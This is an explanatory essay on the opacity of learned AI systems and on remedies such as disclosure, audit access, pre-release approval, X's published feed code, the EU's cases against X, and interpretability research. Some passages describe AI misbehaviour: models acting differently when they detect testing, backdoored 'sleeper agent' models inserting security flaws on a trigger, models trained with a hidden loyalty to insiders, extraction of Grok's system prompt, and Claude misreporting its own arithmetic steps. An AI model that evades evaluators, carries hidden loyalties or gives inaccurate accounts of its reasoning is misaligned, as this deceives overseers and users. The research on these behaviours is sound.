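# The opacity of large AI systems and the case for transparency and pre-release approval

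## Why nobody can simply read a large learned system

Many of the AI systems that now write text, screen job applications or recommend posts are learned systems. Their behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training on data, whereas older software followed rules that a person wrote. This makes them opaque, meaning that the people they affect, or the people responsible for them, cannot find out why they behave as they do. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed two broad remedies. One is to require developers to disclose information about their systems. The other is to delay release until someone outside the company has examined the system or a regulator has approved it, much as regulators approve medicines. How well either remedy can work depends on what there is to disclose or examine.

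If a bank lends by a written rule, its program might contain a line that denies a loan to any applicant who earns less than 20,000 a year. A refused applicant who obtains that line can see why she was refused. She can check whether the bank used the right income and argue that the threshold is unfair. A programmer can find the line and change it.

Now suppose the bank trains a model on the records of past borrowers. The model takes in income, address, employment history and a hundred other facts, and returns a score for the likelihood of repayment. The program still has code, but the code only gives instructions to multiply, add and pass results along, and it would look much the same if the bank had trained the model to forecast the weather. How the model distinguishes one applicant from another depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers set during training.

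### Training, worked with two numbers

Google's *Linear regression*, a lesson on the company's site for developers, describes the basic loop. Training starts with parameters near zero, measures the error, works out which way to move each parameter to reduce the error, moves each one a little that way, and repeats until the error stops falling. Engineers call this gradient descent. A fuller version of *Linear regression*, on a University of Milan site, works the loop through for seven cars. The task is to predict a car's miles per gallon from its heaviness in thousands of pounds, using the formula

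miles per gallon = w × heaviness + b

The model has two parameters, w and b. Both start at zero, so it predicts zero miles per gallon for every car, while the real figures run from 14 to 24. The error, measured as the average of the squared differences, is 303.71. Calculus gives the slope of the error as −119.7 for w and −34.3 for b. Both slopes are negative, so raising either parameter would reduce the error. The lesson moves each parameter by one hundredth of its slope, in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the calculation with the new values. The last row of the table below gives the exact solution for the same seven cars, found with ordinary algebra.

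| Adjustments made | w | b | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 303.71 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.34 | 170.84 |
| 2 | 2.05 | 0.59 | 103.17 |
| 3 | 2.66 | 0.78 | 68.70 |
| 4 | 3.09 | 0.91 | 51.13 |
| 5 | 3.40 | 1.01 | 42.17 |
| Best possible fit | −4.57 | 33.59 | 1.47 |

After five adjustments the error has fallen by 86 percent, but w is positive, so the half-trained model wrongly predicts that heavier cars go further on a gallon. This happened because every prediction started far too low, and increasing w was the quickest way to raise them all. Further training eventually makes w negative. A falling error therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has the relationship right, though with only two parameters anybody can see the mistake.

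The finished model is readable too. For each extra thousand pounds of weight, it predicts about four and a half fewer miles per gallon. Nobody wrote that figure into the program, and the model contains nothing about engines or friction, but each number has a single role that a person can describe in words.

Adding a third parameter is enough to make it impossible to read each parameter on its own. If the model multiplies heaviness by *a* and then by *c*, the product of *a* and *c* replaces *w*. The predictions match the best fit when *a* is 2 and *c* is −2.285, and equally well when *a* is −2 and *c* is 2.285. Somebody who reads only *a* cannot tell whether heavier cars use more fuel or less, because the effect of *a* depends on *c*. Modern AI models have many layers, each feeding its results to the next, so nearly every parameter depends on others in this way.

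The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes general-purpose models, which have billions or trillions of parameters. In a model that processes images, early layers may come to respond to edges and later ones to faces. The model learns these features during training without anyone specifying them. Each piece of information is spread over many of the model's internal units, which makes it hard to isolate the part responsible for a behaviour. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. A person reading one parameter a second would need about 32 years to read a billion of them, and would learn little about how the model works.

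For the cars, the measure of error was exactly what the modeller cared about, but this is not true of language models. Developers first train them to predict the next word across an immense body of text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then adjust the parameters further, rewarding outputs that people prefer and answers that a program can check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that predicting the next word only partly matches the goal of a product that gives accurate and helpful information. So a reader of the parameters could not even assume that they encode what the developer intended.

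Anyone with a system's parameters and the code that runs them can repeat every multiplication that produced an output. They still lack an accurate explanation of the calculation that is short enough for a person to follow.

### Three kinds of opacity, and their remedies

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three kinds of opacity that people tend to conflate when they call an algorithm a black box. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or public body about how its system works. The second is lack of technical skill, since most of the people a system affects cannot read code. The third is a mismatch between computation in very many dimensions and the way people reason, which makes a system hard to understand even for specialists.

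Disclosure removes secrecy, whether the developer publishes the material or shows it to an inspector in confidence. People who lack the skill to read the system need education, or help from intermediaries such as technically trained journalists, expert witnesses and regulators' own engineers. The mismatch is harder to address. Researchers can try to explain the model's internal computations, the bank can choose a simpler model, or an examiner can stop looking for reasons and judge the system by how it performs.

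Suppose the bank publishes all its code, parameters and training records, leaving aside the privacy of past borrowers. The refused applicant cannot read any of it, so she hires a statistician. He runs the model, confirms the refusal, and finds that a different postcode would have led to an approval. This is useful to know, and she could not have learned it without the publication. But he may still be unable to tell her why that postcode counts against an applicant with her income and employment history when it does not count against her neighbour. Publication removes the secrecy and makes it possible to work on such questions, but it does not answer them.

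Disclosure is still worthwhile for such systems. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that legal debate overstates technical opacity and is too lenient about deliberate secrecy. Institutions usually defend secrecy on the grounds that disclosure would give away trade secrets or let applicants game the system. Either claim may be true, but it may also be a pretext, because whoever runs a decision system acts partly on the public's behalf and has private reasons to avoid scrutiny. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore start by disclosing how often the system errs, in which direction, and how errors and outcomes are distributed across social groups, since these figures reveal neither trade secrets nor anything an applicant could exploit. A strong disparity would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the decision-maker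 would have to rebut. They also argue that disclosure need not be all or nothing. Applicants, the general public and competitors use information differently, and a rule can give each a different amount.

Their opening example is a program that Amazon developed to screen job applicants' CVs and that systematically disadvantaged women. Amazon found the bias by testing the program, which is some evidence that people can detect a serious fault without fully explaining the computation behind it.

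The proposal fits best where a system makes one kind of decision and later events show whether it was right, as when a borrower repays or defaults. Even then, the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg extend their framework to systems that generate text and systems that act on a user's behalf, and the motive for secrecy they describe is surely present there. But an error profile is harder to draw up for one assistant that drafts contracts, writes software and answers medical questions.

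### What was inspected may not be what is running

Even complete publication describes a system only as it was on one day. The bank may retrain its model every quarter, and developers of general-purpose AI change theirs more often and in more ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes between a model and a system, and developers change both. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and connections to other software. Developers may also add filters that block harmful requests or answers, and "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools. After release, they continue to train the model on new material and connect it to databases of recent facts.

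An inspection can go out of date in several ways. Continued training changes the parameters, and the developer may release a new version under the same product name. The system may also gain a new tool while its parameters stay the same. For example, a model that could only describe how to move money can move it once somebody connects it to a payment service. Comparing the parameters with the inspected copy would reveal the first two changes but not the last.

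Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator who tests only a commercial product may underrate the underlying model, because the product's safeguards can hide what the model can do. They also ask for stable access, meaning continued access to the same model after the developer has moved on to a newer one. Without it nobody can repeat an evaluation, and a developer could select its best run for publication. A finding about a learned system is of limited use unless the evaluator reports the version, the tools connected to it and the date.

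### Levels of access

What an inspector can find out also depends on the access the developer gives her. With black-box access, she can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access also lets her examine the parameters and internal activity. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) include the ability to retrain the model in white-box access and use "grey-box" for partial views of the interior. They add a category called outside-the-box access for knowledge of how the developer made and deployed the system: training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

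At the bank, an inspector with black-box access could submit invented applications that differ only in the postcode. With white-box access, she could calculate directly which small changes to an application would change the score most, and look for the internal quantities through which those changes act. She might not learn from either that the training records came from a branch whose manager had refused almost everybody from one district. To find that out, she needs the history of the data, which white-box access does not usually include.

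Researchers disagree about how useful black-box access is. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents it as the minimum that any audit requires. It yields concrete evidence about the specific system, it works for any kind of model, and repeating a query thousands of times is easy. The paper also treats the results as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That seems right for the inputs the auditor tried, provided the version is the same, but it is too strong as a general claim. Casper and colleagues point out that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so auditors must guess which ones matter and will miss failures that only an unusual input triggers. A system may also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while the computation behind it remains biased, and a developer who knows the test can correct the outputs on the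 test cases alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has also become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, and when they do, auditors may record behaviour that differs from what users get.

White-box access solves some of these problems. Evaluators can use it to search automatically for inputs that cause failures, and to retrain a copy of the model slightly to see whether it has dormant harmful abilities. Companies have resisted giving this access. Casper and colleagues cite a submission from Google's 2021 lobbying on the European Union's AI Act, which claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input and output tests. They call this claim unsubstantiated. Google was partly right, because the source code of a learned system reveals little on its own, as the bank's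 multiplying and adding shows, but the parameters and training records can reveal more.

Evaluators' time and information matter as well as their depth of access. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, often have black-box access, limited information that they frequently cannot verify, and only days when they might want weeks. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues propose a scale that rises from black-box access with minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update, to white-box access with comprehensive information, for a model with a major advance in capability. They concede that deeper access could leak valuable secrets and take up employees' time,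 but they think that controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and similar measures from other industries can probably contain both problems. Some tools for inspecting a model without exposing its secrets are still too inefficient for very large computations.

### Disclosure, explanation, review and approval

Public debate often uses the word "transparency" for access and for several other things. Disclosure is information that a developer gives to the public, a regulator or an affected person about a system and how it was made, such as which records a bank used to train its model. An explanation is an account of why the system produced a particular result, such as why the bank's model refused a particular applicant. Interpretability is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, so far with partial success. In a pre-release review, an outsider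 examines the system before its release, whether or not the outsider can stop it. Under an approval rule, the developer may not release the system until a regulator agrees.

Having one of these does not guarantee the others. The bank could publish 400 pages on its training data without giving the refused applicant a reason, or give her a reason and publish nothing. A plausible reason may also not be the true one. Casper and colleagues cite a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to which an accurate explanation correctly reflects the reason for an output or the system's actual process. They judge that explanations built from black-box access alone are often unreliable. Asking a language model for its own reasons does not solve this problem, because the answer is another output of the same opaque computation and may not match what happened inside.

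Review and approval differ in who makes the final decision. If reviewers cannot refuse a release, the developer still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating such decisions about general-purpose AI before release. Approval moves the decision to a regulator, who does not need an explanation of how the system works. Regulators approve medicines based on trials even when nobody knows how the medicines work. A person can therefore doubt that anyone will ever read a large model and still favour approval before release.

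### The objection that people are opaque too

A loan officer who rejects an applicant cannot inspect his own neurons, and he may make up his reasons afterwards. John Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether critics who demand full transparency from algorithms apply a double standard, given how little they demand from people. The objection has force, because if the bank's model makes fewer mistakes than its officers did and treats similar applicants more alike, insisting on a complete account of its computation could leave applicants worse off.

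In reply, *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that opacity can threaten the autonomy of the people affected, even when the algorithm performs excellently. An applicant who does not know what counted against her cannot sensibly decide whether to pay off a debt, change jobs or contest the refusal. The same is true when a human official follows an opaque procedure, so the demand for information applies to both and involves no double standard. It is also less than a demand for full transparency, since it covers only what she needs to know in order to act.

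*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) offers a second reply. It grants that human decisions are opaque but observes that societies have worked hard to understand how people decide and what goes wrong, and to build systems that deal with bias and opacity. Courts, for example, give written reasons and hear appeals, and hospitals arrange second opinions. Comparable knowledge of algorithmic decisions is still accumulating. People also tend to regard technology as more objective than human judgement, so they question it less than they would an official.

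A lending model is easier to examine than a human loan officer in one respect. An auditor can present the model with ten thousand applicants who differ in a single detail in an afternoon, which nobody could do with a loan officer. The fact that nobody can read the model's computation is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears.

The remaining concern is how many separate systems make the decisions and who owns them. Loan officers have different prejudices, so an applicant whom one refuses may succeed with another. If every bank licenses the same model, she gets the same refusal everywhere. The model also works fast enough to repeat a mistake thousands of times before a pattern of complaints emerges. The problem is much larger with general-purpose AI. Almost a billion people use such systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a small number of models underpin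 applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread to everything that depends on it. Switching to a competitor's model may not help, because models that different companies developed separately can share weaknesses.

Few organisations can afford to build such a model, because developing a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers in the United States produced 64.5 percent of the notable models of 2024, and developers in China produced 24.2 percent. These companies know what went into the training data and which safety problems came up during development, and they run internal systems more capable than any they sell. An outsider who wants to test a model on the ten thousand applicants before its release needs the developer's permission, unless a law grants the right to test without it.

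## X's recommendation feed, with public code and a single owner

X, the social network called Twitter until July 2023, has published much of the code behind its main feed. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), no other major network has done this, though the researchers in the article doubt that the code helps anyone understand how X works. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and still controls it. X therefore shows what outsiders gain when an owner publishes a learned system's code but doesn't give them access to the running system.

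### How the feed chooses posts

The feed, called For You, appears by default when users open the app. Twitter said in 2023 that it had to reduce roughly 500 million posts a day to a handful for each person. The documentation X published with its code in January 2026 describes how the current version does this.

The system first gathers candidate posts. One component collects recent posts from the accounts a user follows, and another, called Phoenix, searches everyone else's. Phoenix converts the user's past likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, converts each post into a similar list, and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. According to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, it uses the last 128 posts the user engaged with. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

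Phoenix also ranks the posts that remain. For each one it estimates the probability of fifteen reactions, including that the user will like the post, reply to it, linger on it, mute its author or report it. The ranker is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model from Musk's AI company xAI. The software multiplies each probability by a number and adds up the results:

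score = sum of (multiplier × probability) over all the reactions

X calls these multipliers weights, but they are separate from the trained parameters, which are also called weights. Likes and reposts have positive multipliers, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The software then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts scores for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and selects the highest-scoring posts. A final filter removes spam, deleted posts and violent material.

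Two invented posts show how much the multipliers matter. Suppose a like counts 1, a report counts −10, and the only other reaction is a reply.

| | Holiday photo | Attack on a politician |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Probability of a reply | 1% | 5% |
| Probability of a report | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Score if a reply counts 1 | 0.109 | 0.070 |
| Score if a reply counts 10 | 0.199 | 0.520 |

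The holiday photo ranks above the attack if a reply counts as much as a like, but the attack ranks first by a wide margin if a reply counts ten times as much. The model's predictions are the same in both cases, so whoever sets the multipliers can change what millions of people read without retraining the model.

### What X published between 2023 and 2026

Twitter first published its code on 31 March 2023. That system also gathered, ranked and filtered candidate posts, and it already relied on learned models. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that the code did not specify how to rank posts, because models had learned this from users' past behaviour, and that Twitter released neither the models nor the data.

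Readers did find some multipliers, but they reached opposite conclusions about whether a like or a reply counted for more. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023), a blog post that collects reactions to the release, quotes one reader who found that a like gave a post a 30-fold boost, a retweet a 20-fold boost and a reply no boost, which would make a like worth 30 replies. NYU's CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics, relied on a documentation file in which a reply was worth 27 retweets or 54 likes. A user who wanted to know whether the feed rewarded arguments could have found support for either answer, though the two sets of numbers probably came from different parts of the system.

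By January 2026 X had replaced the ranker. The company says it has removed every hand-designed signal and most rules of thumb, and left the ranking to the transformer. The new design is easier to describe, but its code is less informative. Readers could find a hand-designed signal by name and ask what it was for, but they can't look up any preference the transformer may have learned, such as one for a certain kind of author.

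The January release included the scoring formula but not the values of its multipliers. Musk promised updates every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026), but BeInCrypto's *X Algorithm Repo Sits at One Commit 4 Months After Open-Source Promise* found that the code had not changed since the launch. On 15 May, X added code for advertising and for classifying content, along with a small trained version of Phoenix that anyone could run (X, 2026).

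X published another release on 13 August. It was 10 to 15 times the size of the previous one and included the multipliers, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Under one of these multipliers, copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

| | March 2023 | January 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
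|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code for selecting and ranking posts | Much of it | Core system | Adds advertising and classification | 10 to 15 times larger |
| Multipliers | Some values, hard to interpret | Formula only | Formula only | Working values |
| Trained ranking model | Withheld | Withheld | Small version | Code that outsiders used to train their own |
| Users' data for training | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Not reported |

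Suppose a journalist's posts lose half their audience in a week. With the August code, she can see which labels reduce a post's visibility. X also introduced a page called Under the Hood, where users can check whether their own posts carry such labels, but the pilot covers only a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and have posted ten times in the past month. If she finds a label, she may still not learn why she got it, because X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers would exploit them. Cofone and Strandburg warn that this defence can be a pretext, but it is plausible here because spammers adapt to filters.

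If she finds no label, she cannot tell from the code what happened. Further training may have changed Phoenix, her readers' habits may have shifted, or X may have altered a multiplier since the last release. To predict the reach of her next post, she would need the live model, the histories of her potential readers and all the competing posts.

She also has to trust that X runs the code it published. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July 2026 to open the entire codebase after a security review and to let third parties check that it matches the live system. That check would be more useful than another release of code. Outside researchers received early access to the August release, and X says they trained and ran Phoenix independently, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026).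 This is good evidence that the code works, but a copy that researchers train themselves has its own parameters, so it may treat her posts differently from X's own model.

### An experiment that did not need the code

Outsiders can study the feed's effect on people's political opinions without examining the model's internals. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment conducted in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. X let users choose between For You and a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they followed, so the researchers paid people to use one or the other.

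The researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov and randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. The 4,965 people who completed the final survey form the main sample. Before the experiment, 76 percent of them had used the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off. The table gives the differences from people who kept their original feed, in percentage points.

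| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | 95% confidence interval | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | 0.7 to 8.7 | +0.9 |
| Found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 | −1.0 |
| Held an unfavourable view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | 1.8 to 13.0 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | 0.5 to 7.0 | +0.2 |

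Turning the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects. Turning it on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on Gauthier and colleagues' combined index of all the questions on policy and current events. That is roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 55th. Party allegiance and hostility towards the other party did not change.

To see what might cause this, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6 percent of the chronological feed and 17.1 percent of the algorithmic one. Liberal posts were more common in both, but rose only from 32.0 to 33.0 percent. The share from news organisations fell from 26.7 to 11.3 percent, while the share from political activists rose. People who turned the algorithm on also began to follow conservative activists,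 whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. This would explain why turning the algorithm off does little, and why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only turned it off, found no political effect.

The intervals in the table are wide because only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed. Those people had chosen it, so they may have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. Compliance was mostly self-reported, and the effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. The experiment also cannot show whether anyone intended the feed to favour conservative posts. A ranker optimised for engagement could favour them because they attract more of it, and an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Musk owned the company.

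The age of the data is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know what X does now. The fieldwork ended in September 2023, and X had replaced the ranker by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. The result is good evidence that a feed of this kind can shift opinions, but weak evidence about the direction or size of the current feed's effect. Still, Twitter had published its code a few months before the experiment began, and nobody could have discovered these effects by reading it.

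### The argument that opacity concentrates control

Critics of private control over large AI systems argue that opacity gives the owner influence over public debate for which he hardly has to answer. Only the owner can see the whole system, including its parameters, data and live settings, so he can change it without anyone outside noticing. Outsiders need his permission, or at least his tolerance, to study it. Newspapers that depend on the feed for readers, and candidates who depend on it for voters, therefore have no evidence with which to contest their treatment.

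In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Musk was unhappy because his post about the Super Bowl had drawn fewer views than one by President Biden, and that engineers then changed the system to multiply the scores of his posts by 1,000. Musk denied that his posts had received an abnormal boost. If Platformer was right, one man could change the feeds of millions of people within a couple of days. People noticed the change, however, because users saw their feeds fill up with his posts and employees talked to reporters.

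Small changes are harder to catch. Users would surely notice a thousandfold boost, but a 10 percent boost to a hundred friendly accounts would look like ordinary variation to them and could look like routine tuning to most employees. Gauthier and colleagues needed thousands of posts from hundreds of participants to establish a difference of less than three percentage points in the share of conservative posts.

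The code that Twitter released six weeks after the Platformer report did little to resolve the matter. It contained labels such as "author_is_elon" and "author_is_republican", which some readers took as proof of special treatment. Fortune (2023) reported that other observers replied that the code did not show how the company used the labels. Twitter's engineers said the labels were only for collecting statistics, and the company deleted them from the public copy. Outsiders could not tell from the deletion whether the live system had changed.

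The 2025 changes to Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, concern a different kind of control. Like other chatbots, Grok receives a system prompt, a set of written instructions that its developer places before each conversation. In February, users got Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee for making the change without approval. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the prompt and started publishing its prompts.

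Anyone who can read English can understand a system prompt, so publishing it removes the only obstacle, which Burrell calls deliberate secrecy. But this makes only the prompt public. When Grok posted antisemitic messages for several hours in July 2025, xAI blamed a change to code outside the language model.

If xAI's explanations are true, the owner was not in control either, because somebody inside the company changed what a widely used chatbot told people about him and the company's review process failed to stop it. Opacity to the public gave power to Musk and everyone else allowed to edit the prompt. Opacity therefore concentrates control among insiders, and the owner benefits most when he also watches them closely.

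The claim that outsiders need permission is partly wrong, as the feed experiment shows. But Gauthier and colleagues relied on the chronological feed, and they could not have run the experiment in the same way if X had removed that option. With X's cooperation, they could have used a larger sample and checked which feed people actually used.

### Models with a hidden loyalty

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply a similar argument to frontier models in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry about future systems that can do much of the work of officials, soldiers and AI researchers. A company's leader, or a few insiders, could train such a model to secretly serve their interests while behaving normally in tests. Governments and armies might then adopt it, giving those people helpers inside institutions they did not control. If companies also used the model to build later ones,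 it could pass the same loyalty on to those models.

A system prompt could not hide such a loyalty for long, since users have repeatedly extracted prompts. Training could hide it much better, because nobody can read a model's purposes from its parameters. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, provides some experimental support for this. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who did not know the trigger could easily have missed it. But inserting flaws in response to a date is far simpler than pursuing a lasting loyalty with judgement across many situations, and the experiment does not show that anyone could reliably train a model to do the latter.

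One reply is that secret control requires too many people to keep quiet. Training a frontier model takes a large staff, and any employee might object or talk to a journalist. Rivals have a motive to expose a biased product, and customers can compare its answers with those of other models. Outsiders can also measure the product's behaviour, as Gauthier and colleagues did with the feed. The cases from X partly support this reply, because users and employees exposed the reported boost within days and users found the February instruction.

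Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar answer that these checks depend on the need for human staff. As AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, fewer employees have to know what a model is being trained to do. Comparison with rivals also works best against a bias that shows in ordinary use, whereas a hidden loyalty might affect behaviour only on rare and important occasions. They therefore recommend that developers audit models for secret loyalties and have several parties oversee training, so that no small group can alter a model alone. The argument for relying on the existing checks is convincing for today's crude interventions, but much weaker for a company that has automated most of its research, which is the kind of company Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar have in mind.

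### The European Union's proceedings against X

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data, whether or not their owners agree. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by regulators can also request non-public data. The platforms must also assess and reduce the risks they create for society, including risks from their recommendation systems. The European Commission can demand internal documents and fine a company up to 6 percent of its annual worldwide revenue.

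On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million. It objected to the blue checkmark, which anyone could buy and which could mislead users about who was behind an account, to the poor state of X's public ad register, and to X's treatment of researchers. Researchers could no longer access data independently and faced obstacles in X's own procedure, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission gave X 60 working days to propose a remedy for the checkmark and 90 for the other two problems. It approved X's action plan in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

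The fine did not concern how X ranks posts. The Commission has been investigating X's handling of systemic risks since December 2023. In January 2025 it requested internal documents about the recommendation system and ordered X to preserve records of future changes. These records could show what X changed and when, which the published code leaves out. In January 2026 the Commission extended the investigation to the Grok-based ranker and opened another into Grok itself, after users asked the chatbot to undress people, including children, in photographs.

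Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that the Grok investigation still had no outcome on 3 December 2026. She cites a figure of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children, and notes that none of X's three risk reports had assessed Grok. The law required X to look for such dangers in advance, but the company wrote the assessments itself and needed no one's approval before adding the chatbot. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules for AI or better enforcement of those it has.

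The case on X's ranking had not led to a fine either. By December 2026 the Commission had issued 20 preliminary findings under the Act but had fined only Temu, AliExpress and X, and X's fines still totaled €120 million, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Critics call the Commission too hesitant. It replies that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants better services more than fines. Both points are reasonable, but three years is a long time for a feed, and X replaced its ranker during the investigation.

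The European Commission has moved further against TikTok, which has not made its feed's code public as X has. In a preliminary finding in November 2026, it objected that TikTok's recommendations could draw users into "rabbit holes" of similar videos (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, from Boston 25 News, reports that regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to users' stated preferences. TikTok calls the findings inaccurate and can respond before a final decision. The finding suggests that a regulator with legal powers can build a case about a feed's effects without public code.

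Published code could still make an order easier to write. X's formula includes the probability that a user lingers on a post, so the Commission could require X to set that probability's multiplier to zero. Even then, X's Phoenix model might still use past viewing to predict likes and replies, and the Commission would need access to the live system to check.

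## Attempts to look inside a working language model

If X gave the Commission its live parameters, the Commission would still have to work out whether Phoenix uses past viewing to rank posts. The statistician who examined the bank's model had the same difficulty. Interpretability researchers work directly on this problem. Some of the most detailed work on language models comes from Anthropic, which studies its own Claude models with complete white-box access. An outside inspector would rarely have that much access, so these results suggest an upper limit on what an inspector could learn with the same methods.

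### From neurons to features

A language model's layers contain units called neurons, each of which produces a number at every word the model processes. Researchers first tried to interpret neurons one at a time by collecting the inputs that made each one most active. This sometimes worked in models that process images, where they found neurons that responded to cars or wheels. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that most neurons in language models responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, each of which helps represent many other concepts.

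In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a more readable substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained new units, called features, to reproduce the outputs of the original neurons while keeping only a few features active at a time. With 30 million features, each could specialise, and many came to stand for something a person can name. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues call the result a replacement model in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method.

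The researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. They then run a single prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later features and the final answer. Next, they discard the weak connections and group features with similar meanings. The resulting diagram, which they call an attribution graph, shows the route from prompt to answer.

In one of their examples, Claude completes a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce Austin. A more direct connection from Dallas to Austin also contributes, so the model combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

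The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues altered Claude's own internal activity. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features that they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a plausible label, because the hypothesis predicted the particular wrong answer that Claude gave.

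### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The same method shows how much a model's account of its own reasoning can differ from its actual computation. When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. Lindsey and colleagues found that it reaches this answer through two parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out only the last digit. One number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and a feature for that combination activates a feature for sums ending in 5, much as a person recalls an entry in a memorised addition table. The model then combines the two results. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. On this account the estimate can be rough, since anything between 90 and 100 would lead to the right answer.

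Neither path carries a 1. Yet when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers also traced how Claude produced the 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before.

Lindsey and colleagues think that training produced whatever internal steps gave correct sums, and that the model separately learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data. Nothing suggests that the model could report the steps it had used, so there is no need to suppose that it was lying.

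The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in contexts with no obvious connection to arithmetic. One was a table of astronomical measurements, where the model was predicting the end of an observation period. Another was a citation of volume 36 of a scientific journal, where the model had to supply the year. Counting 36 years from 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. An inspector who had seen this feature only in sums would have understood its function too narrowly, and a developer who removed it to correct one fault might have caused errors in citations.

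### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are drawn from these successes, and they say that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

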